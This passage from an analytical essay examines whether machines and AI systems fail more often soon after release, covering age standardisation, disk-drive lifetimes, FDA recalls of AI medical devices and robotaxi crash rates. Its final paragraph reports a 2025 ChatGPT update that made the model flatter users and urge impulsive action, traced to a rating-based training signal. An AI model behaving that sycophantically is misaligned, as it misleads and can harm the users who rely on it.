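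The usual remedy is age standardisation. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, defines an age-standardised rate as the one a population would have if it kept its own age-specific rates but had the age composition of a standard population. The calculation for AI systems would have three steps:

1. Divide the failures in each age band by the exposure in that band to get the age-specific failure rates.
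2. Choose a standard mix of ages, such as 10 percent of use in the first two weeks after release and 90 percent later.
3. Multiply each age-specific rate by its share in the standard mix and add up the results.

For both companies above, this gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 failures per million tasks, which correctly removes the difference between 4 and 1.35.

Standardisation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the company with the 6-week schedule improves its model, so that it fails 8 times per million tasks in the first two weeks and 0.9 times later:

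| | New version every 6 weeks | New version every year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million tasks, first two weeks | 8 | 10 |
| Failures per million tasks, later | 0.9 | 1 |
| Plain average | 3.27 | 1.35 |
| Age-standardised rate | 1.61 | 1.90 |

The 6-week model is now better at every age, but its plain average is still more than twice as high.

The choice of standard can change which of two systems ranks higher only when one is better early and the other late. For example, a model that fails 4 times per million tasks in the first two weeks and 1.5 times afterwards has a lower average failure rate than the yearly model if the standard puts more than about 8 percent of use in the first two weeks, and a higher one if it puts less. Sauerberg found a similar dependence when he used common weights to compare changes in life expectancy. Between 1990 and 2019, Spanish women made slightly more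 progress than Spanish men by one choice of weights and clearly less by another.

A standardised rate makes comparisons fairer, but it is still a single average and doesn't reveal early failures. A figure of 1.9, for example, does not show that the rate was 10 in the first two weeks. Sauerberg recommends that researchers look at age-specific death rates alongside life expectancy, and the same advice applies to machines. Following it requires records of failures and exposure for each age band, which few operators publish.

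### Half a million disk drives

Backblaze, a cloud storage provider, does publish such records, and has released daily data on its disk drives since 2013. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analysed 504,624 drives of known age, of which 31,881 failed. It counted a drive as failed if Backblaze recorded that it had stopped working or removed it because it seemed about to fail. Dividing the failures by about 2 million drive-years of use gives a single rate of 1.59 percent a year.

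The failure rate was far from constant, as their counts by age show (combined here into wider bands after the second year):

| Age of drive | Drive-years | Failures | Failures per 100 drive-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 367 | 107 | 29.2 |
| Days 4–30 | 24,347 | 539 | 2.2 |
| Days 31–91 | 73,664 | 860 | 1.2 |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 332,479 | 3,275 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 years | 413,511 | 5,458 | 1.3 |
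| 2–4 years | 621,515 | 9,957 | 1.6 |
| 4–6 years | 357,637 | 7,265 | 2.0 |
| 6–8 years | 136,716 | 3,650 | 2.7 |
| Over 8 years | 42,790 | 770 | 1.8 |

In the first three days, the drives failed at about 18 times the average rate. The rate then fell quickly and was below average by the second month. It was lowest between three months and one year, then rose until the drives were about seven years old. Amer and Long's fitted model has one component for early failures and another for wearing out, and the early component is larger until a drive is about four and a half months old.

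The early failures hardly affect the average, however. If the drives had failed at 1.0 percent a year throughout their first three months, there would have been about 540 fewer failures, and the overall rate would have been 1.56 percent instead of 1.59. The first three days account for only 367 of the 2 million drive-years, so even a very high failure rate in those days barely changes the average.

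Early drive failures barely lower the mean lifetime, even though a failed drive rarely returns to service, because there are too few of them. By the rates in the table, the excess early failures remove only about one drive in 280, which shortens the mean lifetime by roughly a third of a percent. The mean fell much more in the 100-hour example because the bad start removed nearly two thirds of the systems. Early failures distort a mean lifetime only if they are final and eliminate a sizeable share of the units.

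Wide age bands can hide early failures, as a single average does. Merging the first four rows of the table gives a first-year rate of 1.1 percent, lower than in any of the next nine years. Backblaze wrote in 2021 that "there is almost no left side of the bathtub", meaning it saw hardly any period of early failures. Amer and Long counted each of the first 30 days separately, which makes the early peak easy to see.

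The figure for the first three days is the least certain in the table. Half of the drives had run for more than about a week when they first appeared in the records, and any that failed before being recorded are missing. The 367 drive-years equal three days of use by only about 45,000 drives. If all the drives had been present from the first day and had failed at the rates in the table, the first-year rate would be about 1.3 percent, the same as in the second year, so the early peak would still not show in yearly figures.

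About 1,000 of the failed drives appeared again in the daily data after Backblaze had marked them as failed. Some of the failure marks may have been false alarms, and technicians may have returned other drives to service. Amer and Long therefore had to choose which mark to count as the end of a drive's life, and they used the last one. When they instead counted every mark as a failure and treated the drives as still running between marks, the estimated share of drives surviving ten years changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

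Even the single average depends on which drives an analyst includes. Backblaze's own lifetime figure is 1.41 percent, not 1.59. Amer and Long also got 1.41 percent when they included only models with at least 100 drives still running in June 2026. This excludes models that Backblaze has retired, which had a higher failure rate overall.

The average concealed differences between drive models that mattered more than age. Among models with at least 500 drive-years of use, the worst had about 95 times the failure rate of the best at the same age. Pooling such different models could by itself produce a falling failure rate, through the heterogeneity effect. But Amer and Long gave each model its own overall level of risk and still found that the hazard dropped steeply in the first weeks. This result doesn't show whether individual drives became less likely to fail or the weak ones within each model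 failed first, and the records don't identify the physical causes.

Amer and Long also tested their models' forecasts on nine later years. They compared a failure curve that can only rise or only fall with age against one that can fall at first and then rise. The more flexible curve improved the forecasts, but accounting for the drive model improved them about 4.3 times as much.

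## Are AI medical devices recalled mostly soon after clearance?

Medical devices are among the few AI products with public records that show how old a product was when something went wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices with their authorisation dates, and a database of recalls. These records suggest that a device's first recall is most likely in the first year after clearance, when the rate is about twice that of the next two years. But the main study's finding that 43 percent of recalls came within 12 months of clearance makes the early clustering look stronger than it is.

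About three quarters of these devices are for radiology. Nearly all reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without testing it on patients. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recall under US rules can mean either removing a product or correcting it. A recalled device can therefore stay in use, and its manufacturer may recall it again.

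### The yearly hazard of a first recall

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43.4 percent) came within 12 months of clearance, which the researchers describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They also estimated that 96.6 percent of devices reach one year without a recall, 93.5 percent reach three years and 91.8 percent reach five.

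Those shares are values of the survival function, S(t), with the first recall as the event. If the hazard stays at h between ages a and b, the share without a recall shrinks by a factor of e^(−h) each year, so

h = ln(S(a) / S(b)) / (b − a),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Time since clearance | Calculation | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | ln(1 / 0.966) | 3.5% |
| Years two and three | ln(0.966 / 0.935) / 2 | 1.6% |
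| Years four and five | ln(0.935 / 0.918) / 2 | 0.9% |

The recall rate for AI medical devices in the first year after clearance is about twice the rate in the next two years and nearly four times the rate in years four and five. Recalls are still uncommon at every age, and devices average about 4.7 recall-free years out of their first five.

These hazards are based on few recalls. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) counts 42 authorisations up to 2015, 190 from 2016 to 2019, 405 from 2020 to 2022 and 977 from 2023 to June 2026. Combining these counts with the hazards suggests that roughly 30 of the 60 first recalls came in year one, 20 in the next two years and about six in years four and five. The drop after the first year is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the later drop from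 1.6 to 0.9 percent. One fault can also lead a company to recall several products, so there may be fewer than 60 independent events.

The data are even sparser for older devices. Lee and colleagues' published curve has a row beneath it labelled as the number of devices at risk, but the values (91 at nine years, 88 at twelve and 81 at fifteen) look like survival percentages. If they are, the hazard rises again among older devices. But only about 40 devices were old enough to be followed past nine years, so one or two recalls could account for the rise.

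### Why the 43 percent figure is weaker evidence

Early recalls can make up a large share of all recalls because many devices are new, even if the recall rate doesn't change with age. A device that the FDA cleared in January 2024 could not have had a third-year recall by November 2024. Suppose manufacturers issue two recalls a year for every 100 devices, whatever the devices' age. If researchers follow 100 devices for ten years and 400 newer ones for one year, the older group has 20 recalls, two of them in the first year, and the newer group has eight, all in the first year. Ten of the 28 recalls, or 36 percent, then occur in the first year.

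The AI device list has this problem because it has grown fast. About a third of the 950 devices had entered the market since the start of 2023. Judging by the authorisation counts, roughly a quarter of the devices' combined time on the market fell within a year of clearance. If the recall rate were constant, about a quarter of recalls would also have come in that first year. The actual share was 43 percent, a real but moderate excess.

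The comparison with other devices is weaker still. Lee and colleagues took their baseline from a 2021 paper by Dubin, Simon and colleagues. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* studied 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearances from 2008 to 2017 and followed them to the end of 2019. Each device had at least two years of follow-up, and the average was about seven. At a constant recall rate, about one recall in seven would have come in the first year. The quarter expected for the AI devices is nearly double that, so their youth alone could explain most of the reported doubling. Dubin and colleagues also treated a device's recalls on the same date as one, while Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device.

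Because AI devices are newer, they also look safer when judged by the share recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 6.3 percent of the AI devices, compared with 11.1 percent of the 48,376 devices of all kinds examined in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026). But half of that larger group had been on the market for more than 9.6 years. Dhawan and colleagues warn that the low recall rates of recently cleared devices may partly reflect how little time there has been to recall them.

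Repeat recalls distort the 43 percent figure too. The 60 recalled AI devices averaged three events each, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a few must have had many more than three. One device with 20 recalls in its first year would account for about a quarter of the 79 early events. Repeat recalls don't affect the yearly hazards, because each device leaves that calculation at its first recall.

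Repeat recalls still matter to hospitals, and the rate per device-year is a fairer measure of them than the share that fall in the first year. The 79 first-year recalls occurred over about 900 device-years, or roughly 9 per 100 device-years. The other 103 occurred over some 2,700 device-years, or a little under 4 per 100. By this rough estimate, recalls, including repeats, are more than twice as frequent in the first year as later, though a few devices with many recalls could account for the difference.

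### How the survival estimate handles censoring

Lee and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each device only for as long as researchers can observe it. For example, suppose researchers follow 1,000 devices through their first year and see 30 recalls. Then S(1) is 0.97. Of the remaining 970, only 400 are old enough to have completed a second year, and manufacturers recall eight of those, or 2 percent. The estimate for two years is

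S(2) = 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.951.

The other 570 devices count towards the first year and then drop out, treated as neither recalled nor safe. A plain count would put 30 of the 38 recalls, or 79 percent, in the first year, even though the risk fell only from 3 to 2 percent. The real method makes the same adjustment at every recall date instead of once a year.

With this correction, Lee and colleagues' figures imply that 3.4 percent of devices have a first recall within a year and 8.2 percent within five years. About 41 percent of the devices recalled within five years are therefore recalled in the first year, compared with 21 percent if the hazard were constant. The 41 percent happens to be close to the original 43.4 percent, but it is calculated over the same five-year period for every device and counts each device only once.

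The method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that newer devices will have the same hazard as older ones had at the same age. The first-year hazard comes partly from devices cleared in 2023 and 2024, while the hazard for years four and five comes only from devices cleared before late 2021. If newer devices are worse, they would raise the first-year figure, and the hazard would seem to fall with age even if it stayed constant for every device. Plotting a separate survival curve for each year of clearance would test this.

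### A second study of the same list

A later study gives only partial support. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation and a quarter within 263. The device data came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which used the same FDA list as Lee and colleagues, so the two recall studies cover mostly the same devices. Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices rather than 43, but their three extra months would be expected to add only about four. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team matched devices to recalls.

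Ren and colleagues fitted a Weibull model, a standard formula for lifetimes in which the probability of a recall by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t / λ)^α × e^η).

Here λ sets the time scale and η combines the characteristics of the device. The hazard falls with age if the exponent α is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. For a typical radiology device with a clinical study and no reported safety problems, the model gives a recall risk of 0.31 percent at 30 days, 0.93 percent at 90 days, 1.84 percent at 180 days and 3.69 percent at one year. The risk grows almost in proportion to time, which implies an α of about 1 and a nearly constant hazard. To match Lee and colleagues' survival figures, α would have to be slightly less than 0.6.

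The two results conflict less than they appear to. Their estimates of the first-year risk are close, and Lee and colleagues' figures cannot show how the hazard changes within that year. A Weibull hazard also has to keep rising, keep falling or stay level for the device's whole life. If recalls are rare in the first few months, peak towards the end of the first year and then decline, the best-fitting Weibull curve could be nearly flat.

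The raw dates in the second study also suggest some early clustering. The median recall came 15 months after authorisation, but given the growth of the FDA list, it would have come after more than two years if the hazard had been constant. The model's predictions are also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 12.67 percent for the one-year risk. The evidence that the hazard declines after the first year is therefore fairly good, but there is little sign that recalls are concentrated in the first weeks.

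### Which devices do manufacturers recall?

Hardware made the largest difference in Ren and colleagues' model. Devices that combine software with a machine had 4.45 times the recall hazard of standalone software of the same age (95 percent interval 1.92 to 10.66). Manufacturers had recalled 29 of 239 combined devices and 14 of 664 standalone programs. Some of the early recalls may therefore reflect the early failures common in machines. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) note that safety reports rarely separate the AI component from the hardware, the data transfer and the people using it.

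Mixing the two kinds of device could make the hazard of the whole group fall through the heterogeneity effect, but only slightly. If combined devices had a constant hazard of 4 percent a year and standalone programs 0.7 percent, the overall hazard would fall from about 1.6 to 1.5 percent in five years. Other differences between devices would have to be much larger to produce the decline from 3.5 to 0.9 percent.

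Both studies also link recalls to missing clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for specialty, type of company and period of clearance. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for validated ones. Ren and colleagues found a weaker association. Devices whose records did not state whether a clinical study had taken place had 1.39 times the hazard of those with a study, but the interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. They highlighted the result because they required only an 80 percent probability that the hazard was higher.

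In the first study, publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls, and the adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their products. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hurried launches. A simpler possibility is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. Dubin and colleagues point out that problems are more likely to be found in devices that are used more. These associations concern whether a device is recalled, not how soon, so they cannot explain why the hazard is highest in the first year.

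### Does a recall date mark a failure or its discovery?

Many recalls concern flaws that were present from the first day of sale. Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that manufacturers attributed 42 percent to software design and 8 percent to device design. Manufacturers attributed only seven recalls to a software change or to poor control of such changes. Another 37 were still under investigation, so the share of design flaws could be higher.

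For a design flaw, the recall date shows when someone found the problem and the company acted, so the hazard of a recall mostly reflects how quickly people discover flaws. That hazard would fall with age if users soon ran into the common faults and the manufacturer corrected them (reliability growth). It would also fall if people stopped looking, or if the remaining faults were too rare to notice. Recall dates alone don't show which explanation is right, and they miss the gradual loss of accuracy in some clinical models as patients and equipment change.

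Recall delays make early failures look later than they were. Chen and colleagues note that companies often take a long time to start a recall. If a device first gives wrong results in its eighth month and the recall follows six months later, the record shows a second-year event. Slow adoption also hides early failures, because a new device may be in only a few hospitals during its first year. A hazard of 3.5 percent per year could then represent a much higher rate per patient than the same hazard would later. Nobody can check this from the FDA's records because they do not show how often hospitals used each device.

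A product's life can also begin before its clearance date. Dubin and colleagues explain that, under the 510(k) rules, a manufacturer has to apply again when it makes a significant change to a device. A new version of a ten-year-old scanner can therefore enter the list at age zero, even though most of its parts have been in use for years.

Recall studies may miss smaller software changes. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and they list this as a limitation. There could be many such updates, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices had received software version updates. If companies fix many faults without a recall in the first months, the early failure rate is higher than the recall rate suggests. But such fixes could be just as common later, so the omission may bias the age pattern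 in either direction. Lee and colleagues also list their reliance on public validation reports and the short follow-up of devices cleared after 2022 as limitations.

### Clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require tests on patients before clearance or grant clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said in a news release that the alternative to proper human studies up front was to "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (quoted in Optometry Times, 2025).

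The survival figures roughly suggest how long such a provisional clearance should last. One year would cover about 41 percent of the first recalls expected within five years, and three years would cover about 79 percent. The longer term would also allow for slow adoption and for the delay between a failure and a recall. Neither recall study shows that the required data would have exposed the faults that led to recalls, but if many flaws are present at launch and go unnoticed, a deadline would at least require the manufacturer to look for them.

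The FDA doubts that monitoring devices after release can replace checking them beforehand. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology AI devices from premarket review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Its reasons included the devices' variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of postmarket monitoring.

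## Do driverless cars crash more when they are new to a city?

Driverless cars are the best available test of early failure because one company, Waymo, publishes both the miles its cars drive and their crashes. The FDA's recall records don't include a comparable measure of use. Waymo's cars do not appear to crash more often in newer cities, but its published totals are not detailed enough to rule out a higher crash rate in the first few months. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed far more often per mile in their first weeks than later, but the early rate is based on two crashes in roughly 9,000 miles.

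Most published figures compare driverless cars with human drivers in the same place. A service has an early failure period in a city if its crash rate is higher just after it opens there than it is later. It could have one even if it were safer than human drivers from its first day.

### Four cities of different ages

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises a study by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. They had 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 percent more in Austin.

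The four cities don't show a consistent pattern of early failure. Austin was the newest, and its result fits that pattern, but Waymo did much better in Los Angeles, where it opened to the public in 2023, than in San Francisco, where it opened in 2022. Phoenix has an advantage in the comparison because public rides began there in 2020, before the study period, so any early failures from that year are missing.

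The Austin figure is also based on very few crashes. Companies have to report even minor bumps to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. The IIHS researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22 percent of the 736 they examined from all companies. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes across all four cities.

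Those 64 crashes in 50 million miles come to about 1.3 per million, which is 68 percent below a human rate of about 4 per million. Suppose Waymo drove half a million miles in Austin during its limited service there in 2024. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance. If Waymo also had two, the 95 percent interval for its true rate would run from 88 percent below the human rate to 3.6 times that rate. Even if its true rate were still 68 percent below the human rate, Waymo would have two or more crashes about one time in seven.

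### What happened in Austin and Atlanta afterwards

Waymo's safety dashboard has more recent data, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table shows the dashboard's injury crash rates alongside the IIHS results.

| City | Public service began | Crashes compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Human benchmark | Difference (Waymo) |
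|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | −76% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 2022 | −35% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | −71% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 2024 (limited) | +4% | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | after 2024 | not included | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Driverless cars do as well in the two newest cities as in the older ones. Austin has the lowest injury crash rate of the five cities, and Atlanta's is slightly below that of Los Angeles. The counts are small, about 11 injury crashes in Austin and 7 in Atlanta, but the advantage over human drivers is much too large to be luck. If crashes are treated as independent random events, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 71 to 92 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 74 to 95 percent fewer in Atlanta.

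Austin's two figures, 4 percent worse than human drivers and 84 percent better, are not comparable, because the first includes crashes that damaged only property and the second counts only those in which someone was hurt. The human benchmarks differ too. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. When IIHS looked at injury crashes alone, it found 81 percent fewer for Waymo across the four cities, almost the same as the 82 percent on Waymo's dashboard. The percentages also depend on how dangerous human driving is in each city. Phoenix has a lower Waymo crash rate than San Francisco but a smaller percentage reduction, because its human benchmark is less than a third of San Francisco's.

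The later Austin figures rule out a lasting problem there, but they could hide a bad start. Suppose that in its first million miles in Austin, Waymo had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, at 3.25 per million miles. About three of the 11 injury crashes would then have happened in that first million miles, and the other eight over the next 20 million, a rate of about 0.4 per million. The early rate would have been eight times the later one, but the dashboard would still show an overall rate of 0.52, 84 percent below the human rate.

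Data from Atlanta allow a slightly tighter check. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles there, which works out to about five crashes. Even if all five had happened in the first million miles, the rate would have been 5 per million, still below the human benchmark of 6.44. So Waymo probably did not start out worse than human drivers in Atlanta. By the end of that month, it had driven another 3.2 million miles there and had about two more injury crashes. Its rate fell from 0.9 per million miles to 0.6 over the added miles, but with so few crashes, a drop of that size is not evidence of improvement.

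### Cities missing from the charts

Waymo's dashboard charts only cities where the company has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. This sensibly avoids noisy results, but it leaves out the places where early failures would be happening now. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reported 11 Waymo markets in June 2026, and the dashboard covers five. Those five account for all 271.3 million miles, so the newest cities are missing from the headline average as well as from the city charts.

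Including new cities would probably change the average very little, because they account for few miles. The omission matters more to someone in a new city who wants to know the risk this month. When Waymo adds a city, its first miles enter the total together with all its later miles. Atlanta had 5.4 million miles by the time Waymo added it.

The rule for including cities could also favour those that start well. When Waymo added Atlanta, it said its results there had reached statistical significance. If the company waits for a significant difference from human drivers, and not just for a certain number of miles, a city with a large reduction in crashes will qualify sooner than one with a small one. A city where the cars were no better than human drivers might not qualify at all.

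Waymo doesn't divide its results by time or software version either. It says, correctly, that smaller slices have less statistical power and that recent driving already dominates the total. But Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, as many as IIHS had studied over four years, which is enough for at least a rough comparison across the whole fleet. Comparing the March and June releases gives about 27 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.5 per million miles, against 0.7 for all earlier driving, a difference that chance could explain. Waymo's downloads also list individual crashes with their dates and give the miles driven in each city, and its release notes link to older versions. An outside analyst could use these to estimate crash rates by time since launch, at least for the five cities on the dashboard, though the early rates would be very uncertain.

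Outsiders cannot do even that for the other companies. In a letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. IIHS judged that 50 crashes involving Cruise, a rival of Waymo, would have been reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

NHTSA began investigating the software of Avride, another robotaxi company, in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could change lanes without yielding. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the company said its incidents had declined steadily relative to its mileage. That would be reliability growth,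 the pattern one would expect after an early failure period, but checking the claim requires the mileage figures.

### Tesla's first months in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes two crashes in July, both with minor injuries, and says five of the 14 crashes came in December and January. Tesla at first reported one of the July crashes as property damage only, but added in December that someone had gone to hospital.

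In February 2026, news reports used the crash total to estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits this estimate to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. The mileage was also partly estimated. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January.

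Tesla's own statements suggest fewer miles. On an October earnings call, its executives reported a quarter of a million miles for Austin, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In late January the company reported more than 600,000 total paid robotaxi miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). If all these numbers measured the same thing, the Austin cars would have driven 450,000 miles in the six weeks to the end of November and only 100,000 in the next six or seven weeks.

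The crash and mileage figures in the press estimate probably don't cover the same driving. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area under its robotaxi service, although a human drives or supervises every ride there, so some of the paid miles may come from California. In that case, the Austin cars drove fewer miles than the estimate assumed and crashed more often per mile. But paid miles leave out trips between passengers, and including those would lower the rate.

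Fortune (2025) reported that the cars drove 7,000 miles in their first 31 days. At that pace, they would have reached about 9,000 by the end of July. The table below combines Fortune's figure with Tesla's statements and assumes steady driving between late October and late January. The 2026 crash counts come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post based on NHTSA reports. It counts 24 crashes without a safety monitor through September, in nearly 2 million miles. The July 2026 mileage comes from The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, which reports Tesla's statement that paying customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car.

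| Period | Monitor in car | Crashes | Approximate miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late June–July 2025 | yes | 2 | 9,000 | 220 | 27–800 |
| August–November 2025 | yes | 7 | 380,000 | 18 | 7–38 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | nearly always | 5 | 210,000 | 24 | 8–55 |
| Late January–late July 2026 | no | 6–9 | 380,000 | 16–24 | 6–45 |
| Late July–September 2026 | no | 15–18 | 1.6 million | 9–11 | 5–18 |

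(The three crashes of July 2026 could fall on either side of the earnings call, which is why the last two rows give ranges.)

The crash rate drops steeply after the first weeks. At the autumn rate of 18 crashes per million miles, two or more crashes in 9,000 miles would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them if the mileage is right. If there was a third crash in July 2025, it would move from the second row to the first and make the drop steeper. But two crashes are weak evidence for any conclusion, and in at least one of them the Tesla was moving at only 2 mph when it turned right into an SUV.

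The crash rate did not visibly decline over the following winter. If the press estimates of mileage are right, it rose from about 10 per million miles between August and November to 50 in December and January. The rate may have halved in late summer 2026, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Part of that drop may also come from how the miles were counted, because the 380,000 miles include only paid rides and the 2 million may include empty trips.

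Motorhead instead describes the summer figures as a surge, because crashes without a monitor rose from three a month to nine in August. But about four fifths of all the driverless miles came after the July earnings call, so more crashes were to be expected. Tesla also began driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April and, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. If cars crashed much more in a new city, the overall crash rate might have risen in late summer. It didn't, but most of the miles could still have been in Austin, and Tesla does not report miles by city.

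The crash counts also mix several causes. Electrek reviewed the descriptions of Tesla's first 17 crashes and concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, since many involved inattentive people hitting the robotaxi from behind or the side. Motorhead found five in which a remote operator was driving. Better software would do little to prevent either kind of crash, so a period of early software failures could be hard to see in the total.

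Tesla has since introduced a new vehicle in Austin, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It entered commercial service on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Only four involved the driverless version. The rest involved human-supervised cars with steering wheels and pedals, in Austin and three other places. Most of the crashes were minor, including one contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph. Without the number of miles driven, the count doesn't show whether the crash rate was high or low.

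### Disengagements in California, 2017–2019

An older set of data does have mileage for several companies. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode during a test. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. Their model for each company is

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt).

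Here e^α sets the starting rate, and the rate per mile is multiplied by e^β each month. A factor of 0.93 means the rate falls 7 percent a month, and a factor of 1 means it stays the same.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 0.979 | 0.95–1.01 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 0.930 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 0.864 | 0.80–0.94 |
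| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.008 | 0.96–1.05 |

Cruise and Pony AI improved quickly, with monthly declines that compound to about 58 and 83 percent over a year. Waymo had the lowest rate, and its slight decline can't be distinguished from no change. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as random events would, so Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to match. Zoox's rate stayed level, but it had driven too little for a firm conclusion.

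This is good evidence of reliability growth at two companies, but weaker evidence of an early failure period. Time is measured by calendar date rather than from when the cars arrived, and Waymo's project had begun in 2009. The model also assumes the same percentage change every month, so it could not detect a steep fall in the first few months that then levelled off. Disengagements also depend partly on the test driver. The rate can fall because the software improves, because drivers learn to trust it, or because the company moves its tests to easier roads.

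### Freeways as new territory

A driverless car can also be new to a type of road in a city where it already operates. Waymo's dashboard covers only surface streets, because the company has driven relatively few freeway miles and plans to report them separately once it has enough for a comparison. The dashboard's crash rates therefore exclude any early failures on freeways.

Even a freeway crash rate would miss some early failures. Suppose a driverless car on one of its first freeway trips enters a lane closed for construction but hits nothing. The crash rate would not change, although the operator might have to suspend freeway rides until it had corrected the software. To catch such failures, a regulator would need to count events such as entering a closed road or ignoring police, and divide the total by freeway miles alone. In its letter, the Office of Senator Markey asks NHTSA to collect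 reports of traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles, along with mileage and road type.

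## Do chatbots and AI agents fail most in the weeks after release?

Several of the best-known failures of chatbots and AI agents came within days of a release or an update, and the companies traced most of them to that change. But no public incident list or outage log gives the failure rate per task at each point after release, so we cannot tell whether it is highest in the first weeks. The lists also over-represent early failures, because journalists, testers and users look hardest at a system when it is new.

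### Five episodes, dated from the change

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

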